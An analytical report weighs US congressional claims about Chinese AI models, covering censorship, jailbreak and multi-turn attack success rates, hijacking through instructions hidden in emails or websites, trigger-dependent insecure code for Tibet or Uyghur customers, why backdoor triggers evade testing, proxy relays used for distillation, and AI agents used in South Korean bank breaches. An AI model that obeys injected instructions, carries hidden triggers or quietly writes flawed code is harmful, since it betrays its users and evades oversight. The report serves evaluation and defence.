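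This kind of bias rarely comes up in routine customer service, such as refund requests. It could come up on a travel platform with listings in Taipei or Hong Kong, where a guest may ask about entry rules and get an answer that follows Beijing's view of which country the city belongs to. If Kimi's results are typical, Chinese-speaking guests would be more exposed than English-speaking ones. In coding, a refusal is a nuisance, but the programmer can see it and switch to another model. The letter's warning about "laundering Chinese government information controls" applies much more to a news or research assistant than to Airbnb's chatbot.

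It has become harder to check whether newer models are more or less biased. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and published results on capability and cost, but not censorship. Its July assessment of a Zhipu model covered safeguards but also omitted censorship. These omissions support Ro Khanna's complaint in August that the center had stopped publishing findings on censorship.

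### How easily the safeguards give way

The letter called Chinese models "by measurable standards, unsafe," and cited two tests of DeepSeek. Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, ran the first in January 2025 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from a public collection of 400, covering subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a way to get DeepSeek's R1 model to comply with each request. It succeeded on all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50.

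The letter's other figure comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models, an R1 update called R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates," so the evaluation also served a political purpose, but that purpose would not easily explain so wide a gap.

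The chairmen left out how other models did on Cisco's test, in which DeepSeek failed on all 50 requests. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26 percent, and the rest failed on 36 to 96 percent, SecurityWeek reported. The model at 96 percent, or 48 requests, was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have damaged its safeguards. That explanation is less convincing given that Llama did nearly as badly without those methods.

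Ten months later, Cisco researchers Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared eight open-weight models from several countries in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then tried longer conversations in which the attacker starts with something harmless and works up to the forbidden request. The percentages show how often the attacks worked.

| Model | Developer | Single prompt | Conversation |
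|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral, France | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba, China | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft, US | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu, China | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, US | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google, US | 15% | 26% |

Attacks made in conversation succeeded 71 percent of the time on average against the three Chinese models and 52 percent of the time against the four American ones. The differences between models from the same country are much larger than this gap. Zhipu's model did better than Microsoft's, and Meta's did worse than any of the Chinese models. Chang and colleagues think the developer's priorities explain most of the spread. Meta openly leaves it to its users to add safeguards, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in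 their technical reports. An AI model judged which attacks had succeeded, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Cisco also sells the kind of protection its researchers recommend.

Paying for a closed American model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 such models and found that conversational attacks worked between 8 and 88 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 11 percent of these attacks and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 73 percent, close to DeepSeek V3.1's result. Turning on the reasoning mode of one xAI model cut its failure rate by 45 percentage points. A company that chose a model by its country of origin could therefore end up with weaker safeguards than it had before.

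By mid-2026 the early results still described DeepSeek's models, but not Chinese models as a group. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every openly harmful request but that attackers with little skill got around its safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did far better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models in the test, though much more often than American ones.

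CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' external filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. The comparison is fair for a buyer, who would get the American filters as part of the service, but it may exaggerate the difference between the underlying models. GLM-5.2 never refused to help build working attacks when the task didn't sound malicious, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same permissiveness in Moonshot's newest model.

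Testers also disagree. The security company F5 publishes an index of how well models resist common jailbreaks and hidden instructions, with higher scores meaning more resistance. F5's *Chinese open-weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* reports July 2026 scores of 47 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, 81 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 93 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Cisco had found the reverse order for the two Chinese developers, with an earlier Zhipu model much harder to break than an earlier Qwen. The two companies tested different versions with different attacks, and either difference could explain the reversal. F5 concluded that neither the provider nor the model family is a reliable guide to how well a model resists attacks.

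A hotel chain that runs a poorly protected model mainly risks embarrassment. A prankster may get its chatbot to write something vile or criminal under the hotel's name, and in a customer service chat he can send as many messages as that takes. He gains little that he couldn't get at home, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The chain can also put its own filter between the model and the guest, which would be wise with an American open-weight model too.

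Hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions make a model misuse its tools, is more serious. The attacker can do this without talking to the model, by hiding the instructions in material it reads while it works. CAISI gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples. DeepSeek's models did badly against such attacks in CAISI's 2025 test, but here too, within a year the finding no longer applied to Chinese models in general. In the 2026 assessment, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, although it gave way sooner than closed American models did when an automated system kept generating new attacks.

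### Political triggers and insecure code

CrowdStrike's study, one of those cited in the letter, used ordinary programming tasks rather than political questions. Its researchers wrote 50 tasks, such as handling payments or storing passwords, and 121 short descriptions of whom the model was working for, including one with no details. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model graded the code for security flaws and agreed with a human expert on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

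When prompts gave no details about the customer, R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time, which CrowdStrike considered a good result for a model of its age. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a location irrelevant to the task, the figure rose to 27.2 percent.

CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50 percent, and the chairmen wrote that such terms made "these models" significantly more likely to produce insecure code. The Tibetan description produced 68 vulnerable programs in 250 answers and the plain one about 48, an increase of eight per hundred answers. That difference could be partly luck, especially since it is the most striking example out of 121. The finding is still credible because mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly worse code, and chance alone would not favor subjects that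 the party censors.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, with user accounts and an administrator's page. The model built a working site that did not check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the members' data. Every repetition produced severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were far milder.

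CrowdStrike suggested that R1's bad code for disfavored groups might be a side effect of training the model to speak of Falun Gong or the Uyghurs in the party's terms. Such training may also give those words generally negative associations, which then affect unrelated work. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught R1 to write bad code for these groups. It could not test its explanation, since only DeepSeek knows how it trained the model.

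The effect can also spread beyond DeepSeek's own base models. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. That version often showed an even stronger bias, yet a record that listed only its base model would show an American model. This is a good reason for the committees' interest in provenance, which covers training data as well as the base model.

Booz Allen ran a similar test in May 2026 on five newer models: four Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the code each model wrote for an unnamed customer with the code the same model wrote for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for the agency. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's rose by 20 percent or less, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. The firm reported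 that ordinary security scanners often missed the flaws.

If the result for Qwen3-Coder holds up, it matters more than CrowdStrike's, because American companies work for federal agencies far more often than for power plants in Tibet. There are several reasons to wait for a replication. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, largely because the models refused so many requests. An even split across five models and 27 customer descriptions would leave seven or eight programs for each pairing, although the firm repeated some key tests up to 15 times. CrowdStrike's much larger study also included customers "based in the USA" and government organizations, and did not single out either as a trigger.

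The choice of models is a bigger problem. Booz Allen compared Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable and expensive models of its time, with four cheap open-weight models. The test included no cheap American model, so nobody can tell whether the Chinese models did worse because they were Chinese or because they belonged to a cheaper class of model. Booz Allen sells AI testing to the government, and it used the study to recommend banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure.

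None of this has much to do with Airbnb's known use of Qwen. The chairmen cited a coding study against the company, but it had told the public only about using Qwen for customer service, and a support chatbot doesn't write software. The study would have been more relevant in the letter to Anysphere. However, Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, the only Chinese model in Booz Allen's test whose code did not get worse for a government customer. Anysphere's further training could have made that code more or less secure.

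Even when nobody had mentioned politics, 19 percent of R1's answers had a flaw, which suggests that a company needs to review and test AI-written code whichever model wrote it. The same review will catch many of the extra flaws that a trigger causes, though not all of them, according to Booz Allen.

### From DeepSeek to Qwen

The chairmen reasoned that Qwen must have DeepSeek's weaknesses because Alibaba and DeepSeek are subject to the same content rules. The CAISI, Cisco and CrowdStrike studies that the letter cited for those weaknesses included no results for any Qwen model. Qwen is also not derived from DeepSeek's work. Stanford HAI notes that Alibaba was developing it long before DeepSeek became famous.

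The inference works best for censorship. Two companies that have to satisfy the same regulator will probably train their models to avoid the same subjects, and Booz Allen found that all four Chinese models it tested refused some politically sensitive work. But the rules let developers choose the method, and Kimi's low score in English suggests that some do little more than they have to.

Censorship is a poor explanation for the jailbreak results. Rules against criticizing the Chinese Communist Party do not explain why a model would help with a phishing email. Llama failed almost as often as DeepSeek, although Meta was under no such rules, and GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even though its developer, Zhipu, was under them. The evidence on insecure code is mixed. CrowdStrike's explanation does involve political training, but Kimi K2.5 comes from a company under the same rules, and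 its code did not change when the customer was a federal agency.

Direct tests of Qwen were available and would have been better evidence for the chairmen. Chang and colleagues published theirs five months before the letter. Qwen3-32B's safeguards failed in 86 percent of conversations, compared with 80 percent for DeepSeek. This supports the claim that this version of Qwen had weak safeguards, but not that Chinese law was the cause, because Llama 3.3, an American model, failed in 87 percent. Booz Allen's test of Qwen3-Coder, in which Qwen did much worse than DeepSeek, came out only after the letter. The chairmen were right that Qwen had problems of this kind, but they were wrong to call them identical to DeepSeek's and had no good evidence that Chinese law caused them.

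Airbnb's own exposure may differ from what these tests suggest, because it runs customized versions of Qwen, and further training can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards. F5's score for Qwen3.5 also suggests that Alibaba has improved on the version Cisco tested. The most useful evidence would be a security test of the models Airbnb runs, which the chairmen requested in the same letter.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee published a more careful version. The joint report's fifth finding is that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." This raises the possibility of undiscovered faults without claiming that all of the models share the same faults.

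### Why testing can miss a backdoor

The chairmen asked Airbnb about hidden triggers, which are one kind of backdoor. The term can also mean a secret way to access software, added by the model that wrote the code. Either kind could be deliberate, and CrowdStrike's results show that a model's weights can encode behavior that depends on a trigger.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor of either kind. Booz Allen saw no model insert one into its code and wrote that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. CrowdStrike also thought the flaws were unlikely to be intentional. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complained that CAISI's 2025 evaluation had started a panic about spying although it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He is right that the evaluation contained no such evidence, but CAISI was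 measuring how the models respond to known attacks, not searching for a hidden trigger.

Such a search is very difficult. Suppose a developer trained a model to misbehave when it sees a particular sequence of four words, chosen from the 10,000 most common. There are 10,000 trillion such sequences, so a tester who could try a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. The model would pass every test until she hit the right one, and reading its weights wouldn't help her find it. CrowdStrike's researchers succeeded because they could guess what to look for. They acknowledged that political biases were "to some extent" easy to anticipate, but someone planting a backdoor would pick a trigger that nobody would guess.

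A tester who guesses the trigger can still miss the problem, because models vary their answers and the same prompt can produce good code once and bad code the next time. Booz Allen notes that many companies run each test prompt only once before they buy. If a trigger caused harmful behavior in one answer out of 20, a single run would miss it 95 percent of the time, and 15 runs would miss it almost half the time. For an effect as small as the one Tibet triggered in R1, a tester would need around 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it to have a good chance of telling the effect apart from random variation. Few companies test on that scale, which is one argument for the committees' proposal that the government do it systematically.

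The absence of evidence is therefore only mildly reassuring. There are other reasons to doubt backdoors are common. Once a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can keep examining them for years with better tools. If a backdoor were proven, Alibaba or Moonshot would lose customers all over the world. The developer also can't choose who downloads the model or what they connect it to, and can't be sure a backdoor will survive a customer's further training. These drawbacks would matter less to a government that wanted a single intrusion in a crisis and didn't mind harming the company.

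A company that receives the chairmen's sixth request can say whether it looked for backdoors, but the most it can report from a search is that it found none. That answer would be nearly as true of an American open-weight model. The difference is how far the company trusts the developer and the government behind it, which a security test can't settle.

The harm a backdoor could do depends on how the model is used. Anyone can type the trigger into a public chatbot, but if the chatbot can only write replies, the worst result is a bad reply. A chatbot with access to bookings and email could leak data, just as a hijacked one could, and the same restrictions would help. In a coding tool, the trigger might be a detail about the customer in the surrounding files, such as a defense contractor's name, so nobody would have to type it in. The model would then write a security flaw into software that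 other organizations install, and the flaw would remain after the company had replaced the model.

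## Copying from American models and the spread of hacking ability

The House committees also accused Chinese developers of building their models by copying American ones. In the third finding of the November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models." Their fifth finding was that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable. The foreword's main example of these risks is hacking.

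### How a developer in Beijing gets answers from Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models from China, so developers there usually need a middleman to use Anthropic's model, Claude. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP described how this trade works. The middleman runs a relay, a program that sends a customer's request to Claude through one of many accounts and passes back the answer, so Anthropic sees only the account. One relay business, BianXie AI, appeared to use accounts tied to American universities.

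If Anthropic closes an account, the relay moves the traffic to another. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Running a relay takes little skill because two free programs automate most of it. People have copied and modified them about 11,000 times.

Some relays are large businesses. CloseAI's customers included Alibaba, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities, and its website advertised "model distillation training." Chatfire supplied more than 70 smaller relays and handled over $1 million of API use a day. The select committee did not say how much of this use was distillation. Much of it was probably ordinary use, since Chinese programmers also want to use Claude and cannot easily buy access directly.

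Unlike a programmer, an AI developer collecting training data sends prompts in bulk, sometimes running a new account at full capacity from the start. It also seeks the model's reasoning, because worked solutions are more useful for training another model than answers alone. American developers often hide that reasoning, so those collecting the data try to get the model to reveal it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts that ask a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

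The select committee also claimed that the Chinese state could read every prompt because the relays' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. This claim goes too far, since such traffic is normally encrypted and a telecom company can see its destination and volume but not the text. The relay's operator can read the text, so anyone with secrets has good reason to avoid a relay.

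### What the American developers reported

In a letter to the select committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI said that most of the hostile distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, with some from Russia, and that DeepSeek had hidden its requests behind other companies' routers. OpenAI had earlier told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 model used reasoning structures and phrases like those of OpenAI's models. That resemblance is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because the web by then contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any developer that trained on the web would have picked some of it up.

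Anthropic followed on February 23, reporting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures the committees have quoted ever since. The figures came from Anthropic alone and concerned only Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), but the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributed them to several American developers in their letter to Anysphere.

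The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach that in a few weeks, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. Coordination is easier to see across accounts. In one case, a Chinese developer moved half its traffic to a new American model within a day of its launch, which suggests an organized program with one set of instructions.

Google also reported a sharp rise in such attacks on its Gemini models, though not only from China. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, far fewer than the 16 million Anthropic reported. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This was the first of these accusations to involve Alibaba, which developed the models Airbnb uses, and it came after the chairmen's letter to Airbnb.

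Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic linked particular accounts to particular developers, because the records belong to Anthropic. Still, OpenAI and Google separately described similar activity, and the relays advertise their services openly, so large-scale distillation very likely took place.

### From the White House memo to the September advisory

The White House endorsed the accusation in a memorandum of April 23, known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign groups based mainly in China were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection," as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Anthropic had published about the same number two months earlier, so the memo may have added little evidence of its own. The White House also promised to share information with American developers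 and to look for ways to hold the foreign groups accountable.

On July 22, Kratsios's office stated that Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform" for distilling American models, in the words of the House Homeland Security Committee. It also said that Moonshot had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorized to obtain, probably a reference to chips under export restrictions. The claim about the platform was tentative. The chairmen cited the statement nine days later when they asked DoorDash whether it had reconsidered using Kimi.

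The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8. The agencies accused six developers of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

| Developer | Period | American models | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
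| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Coding and mathematics, with data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding, customer service dialogue and images |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Zhipu | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

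The agencies also said the developers kept costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, so each answer became cheaper the more a team used the account. If an American company blocked one route of access, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

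The list of models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled by mid-2025 can't be right as written, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download without an account. These slips suggest careless drafting and make the lists unreliable about which models were used to train which, but they don't cast much doubt on whether the campaigns happened.

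The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web pointed out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies called even this knowledge only likely. The chairmen made neither distinction in their November foreword, where they wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap."

### How Beijing and the industry answered

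The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander," according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six developers responded to requests for comment. The embassy's general denials don't answer the specific claims about accounts and traffic, although the developers would have little to gain from discussing those claims in public.

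Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that NSTM-4 came weeks before President Trump's trip to Beijing, and KEYT reported that the advisory preceded a planned visit by Xi Jinping to Washington. The timing gave the administration a reason to sound severe, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same accusations before either visit was close.

American companies gave the more substantial reply. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They argued that nearly everyone in the industry uses distillation to test and improve models, and that the government should deal with unlawful extraction through targeted rules. On August 10, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and openly described how it had used distillation in training.

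These companies have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone allowed to buy them, and Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of open models. But they did not defend the use of fake accounts, and they disagreed with Anthropic and OpenAI mainly about how broad the rules should be. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers face copyright suits over the data they used to train their own models, which weakens their moral objection to copying more than their evidence that it happened.

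### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence is indirect, because a company can put great effort into something that improves its product only a little.

Distilled text is a small part of a model's training data by volume. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 80 billion tokens, split among three developers. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 185 times that total.

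However, distilled text has a larger effect than its volume suggests. Developers mostly use it late in training, when a model that already knows a great deal learns to reason through problems, write working code and use tools. At that stage, a fairly small set of excellent examples can make a large difference. The agencies' list is consistent with this, since it consists largely of reasoning, coding and agent skills. Distillation is therefore a plausible explanation for how quickly Chinese models acquired these skills, but a much weaker one for their general knowledge or for how little they cost to run.

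The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

The distilled data also would not have cost much at list prices. GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens in January, so 80 billion tokens would have cost about $385,000, and less than $4 million even at ten times that price. The fake accounts saved the developers some money, but mainly gave them access to models that no one would sell them for this purpose.

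Chinese developers also legally buy labeled examples from American firms, such as questions with answers that a person has written or graded. This trade is reportedly worth $500 million a year, though the chairmen's foreword gives no figure. IANS reported that the committees urged the government to scrutinize these sales. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese developers spend over a thousand times more on American data each year than the 80 billion tokens would have cost at GPT-5.2's price. Spending doesn't show which data is more useful, but since developers bought some of the data, "stolen" is too simple a description of what Chinese models learned from Americans.

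Even the House Select Committee on the CCP named other causes of China's progress. It wrote that China had some of the best AI engineers in the world and also relied on imported chipmaking equipment, advanced memory, and American chips rented through foreign data centers. Separating these causes from distillation would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the Chinese developers could do.

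### What a company that downloads the model risks

It would be hard to hold Airbnb or DoorDash responsible for breaches that Alibaba or Moonshot committed before either American company downloaded anything. Airbnb and DoorDash did not open the fraudulent accounts, and a developer's terms of service bind the people who agree to them. The legal case against the Chinese developers is also uncertain. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The select committee conceded that it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law did not always cover the conduct.

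The legal risk therefore lies mostly in the future. New rules could make a distilled model harder to use. If that happened, DoorDash's ability to switch most of its systems almost immediately would help it more than any argument about who copied whom. A company that knows of the accusations may also struggle to explain to customers or investors why it ignored them.

It is difficult to tie the accusations to a particular product. For Moonshot, the agencies singled out Kimi K2 and K3, but Anysphere built Composer 2 on K2.5 and DoorDash used K2.6 for code review. Those versions may have inherited something from K2. The accusation that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service dialogue is closer to Airbnb's business. But Airbnb was already praising Qwen in October 2025, at about the time this distillation allegedly began, so at least the first version it used probably benefited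 little.

The chairmen acknowledged to DoorDash that distillation alone is not a sign of malicious code. But it can leave a model with weaker safeguards, because a developer that copies answers about programming does not automatically copy the original model's refusals. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep much of the original's ability but lose some of its safeguards.

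The three agencies advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the copied data would be worth less. If a Chinese developer trains on altered answers without noticing, its model may learn small errors, and an American company that downloads the model will get them too. According to the same advisory, Chinese developers do check for altered answers. The Next Web also objected that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and never know.

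### Zhipu's newest model and the six-month gap

An exploit is a program or a series of steps that uses a flaw in software to break into a system. Writing one used to require an expert, who had to find the flaw, work out how to use it, and get past the system's other defenses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could do all of this by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

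Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an assessment published by Anthropic, found that the model could also build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits when customers consider Chinese models dangerous. But on September 17, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, which supports the assessment's more important finding, about the model's hacking ability.

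Zhipu had delayed publication of the weights on safety grounds, which a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese developer had publicly done before. According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's actions, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and the chairmen wrote that anyone could remove such safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

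Some of GLM-5.3's hacking ability probably came from Zhipu's own training rather than from copying American models. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so Zhipu is unlikely to have collected its answers in bulk. The agencies accused Zhipu of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and any such distillation may have helped GLM-5.3 with programming in general.

The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in cybersecurity. Their evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced that model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), published five weeks before the committees' report, gave a longer lag.

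The two figures are fairly close, but they measure different things. The chairmen compared one model with one earlier model, while Epoch looked at open-weight models more broadly. American developers had also kept improving their models since April, so catching up with Mythos Preview did not mean catching up with the best American model of September. The chairmen's claim is weak as a statement about time. Raschka's later comparison put the best Chinese model only three months behind in general ability, so the gap in hacking seems relatively wide.

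The claim is stronger if the emphasis falls on "safely." A six-month gap is reassuring only if six-month-old American models are harmless. Anthropic considered the model it had in April too dangerous to release, so a Chinese copy of that ability, free to download in September, is a serious matter even if the gap hasn't narrowed.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The foreword calls South Korea "an early warning." On September 30, news emerged that hackers had broken into several of the country's financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) described the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Early reports said at least seven companies and 68,000 people were affected. By October 14, the official count had reached 16 companies and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven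 cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected, while KB Kookmin Bank said 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Shinhan's exposed records included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates penetration testing. Companies normally use such tools to find holes in their own defenses before criminals do. ARTEX scans for weaknesses and plans a route of attack, using a language model for the reasoning.

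CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Grok and Claude Code are American, so the attacker did not rely on Chinese technology alone. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It did not name a suspect, and the police had not yet established whether one person or a group was responsible.

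The breaches show that Chinese models can help with real crimes, but they don't show how much GLM-5.3's special abilities mattered. DeepSeek's Flash model is, judging by its name, one of the company's smaller ones. The banks also may not have been difficult targets, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 South Korean financial companies they reviewed.

A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off a criminal once it notices him, as xAI could with Grok, but nobody can cut off a person who runs DeepSeek or GLM-5.3 on his own computer. This is the strongest objection to releasing open-weight models, and it would apply equally to an American one with the same abilities.

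### Military buyers of the same models

The July tender that required DeepSeek was one of several Chinese military purchasing records that the committees found. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five:

- **October 2024:** a notice asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network.
- **January 2026:** the military sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek.
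- **May 2026:** a software project called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network with no internet connection.
- **July 2, 2026:** a notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions.
- **July 10, 2026:** a notice for a cyber training facility specified DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."

Most of this is office work, software development and medicine, which any large organization might want a language model for. The July 10 notice is the most worrying because it concerns attacks, but it describes what the military wanted to buy for training. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used the model.

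In an annex, the committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, the month Zhipu presented GLM-5.3. The committees understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The classified annex may contain more. On the public evidence, the visits are a reason to suspect Zhipu but have no clear bearing on Alibaba or Moonshot.

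If Airbnb stopped using Qwen and DoorDash stopped using Kimi, a hacker in Guangdong or a military office in Beijing could still run the same weights. The two companies pay the developers nothing, so they are not financing the next model. At most, their use helps its reputation a little.

A restriction on American use could even do some harm. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders of computer systems, for instance by finding a flaw before an attacker does. A small utility without access to a restricted American model might want it for that reason. If Washington barred the utility from using GLM-5.3, attackers would still have it, and the utility would be at a disadvantage unless it could get an American model that worked as well.

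## The restrictions the committees proposed

News outlets described limits on Chinese models four months before the committees recommended any. On July 8, Cooper wrote in Engadget that the US wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* said Congress was weighing procurement limits. Both outlets were relaying CNBC's report, but no committee member proposes a restriction in the passages that other outlets reproduced. The specific ideas came from two analysts at Washington think tanks.

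### Who suggested what in July

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the Trump administration could consider procurement bans, which would stop government agencies and the companies that serve them from using Chinese models. He thought a general ban was "ultimately impossible" because anyone can get the weights from the internet, and he added that an attempt might raise free-speech problems. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reproduces his remarks alongside those of Daniel Remler of CNAS, who discussed telling companies about the models' risks and vulnerabilities. (Outlook India credits both men with both ideas.)

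Garbarino called reports of a Chinese model's hacking ability "highly alarming." Andy Ogles, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, warned that Chinese models could become the default foundation of the global digital economy. An unnamed committee aide said the committees were examining whether the United States had a good enough strategy for its own open-weight models.

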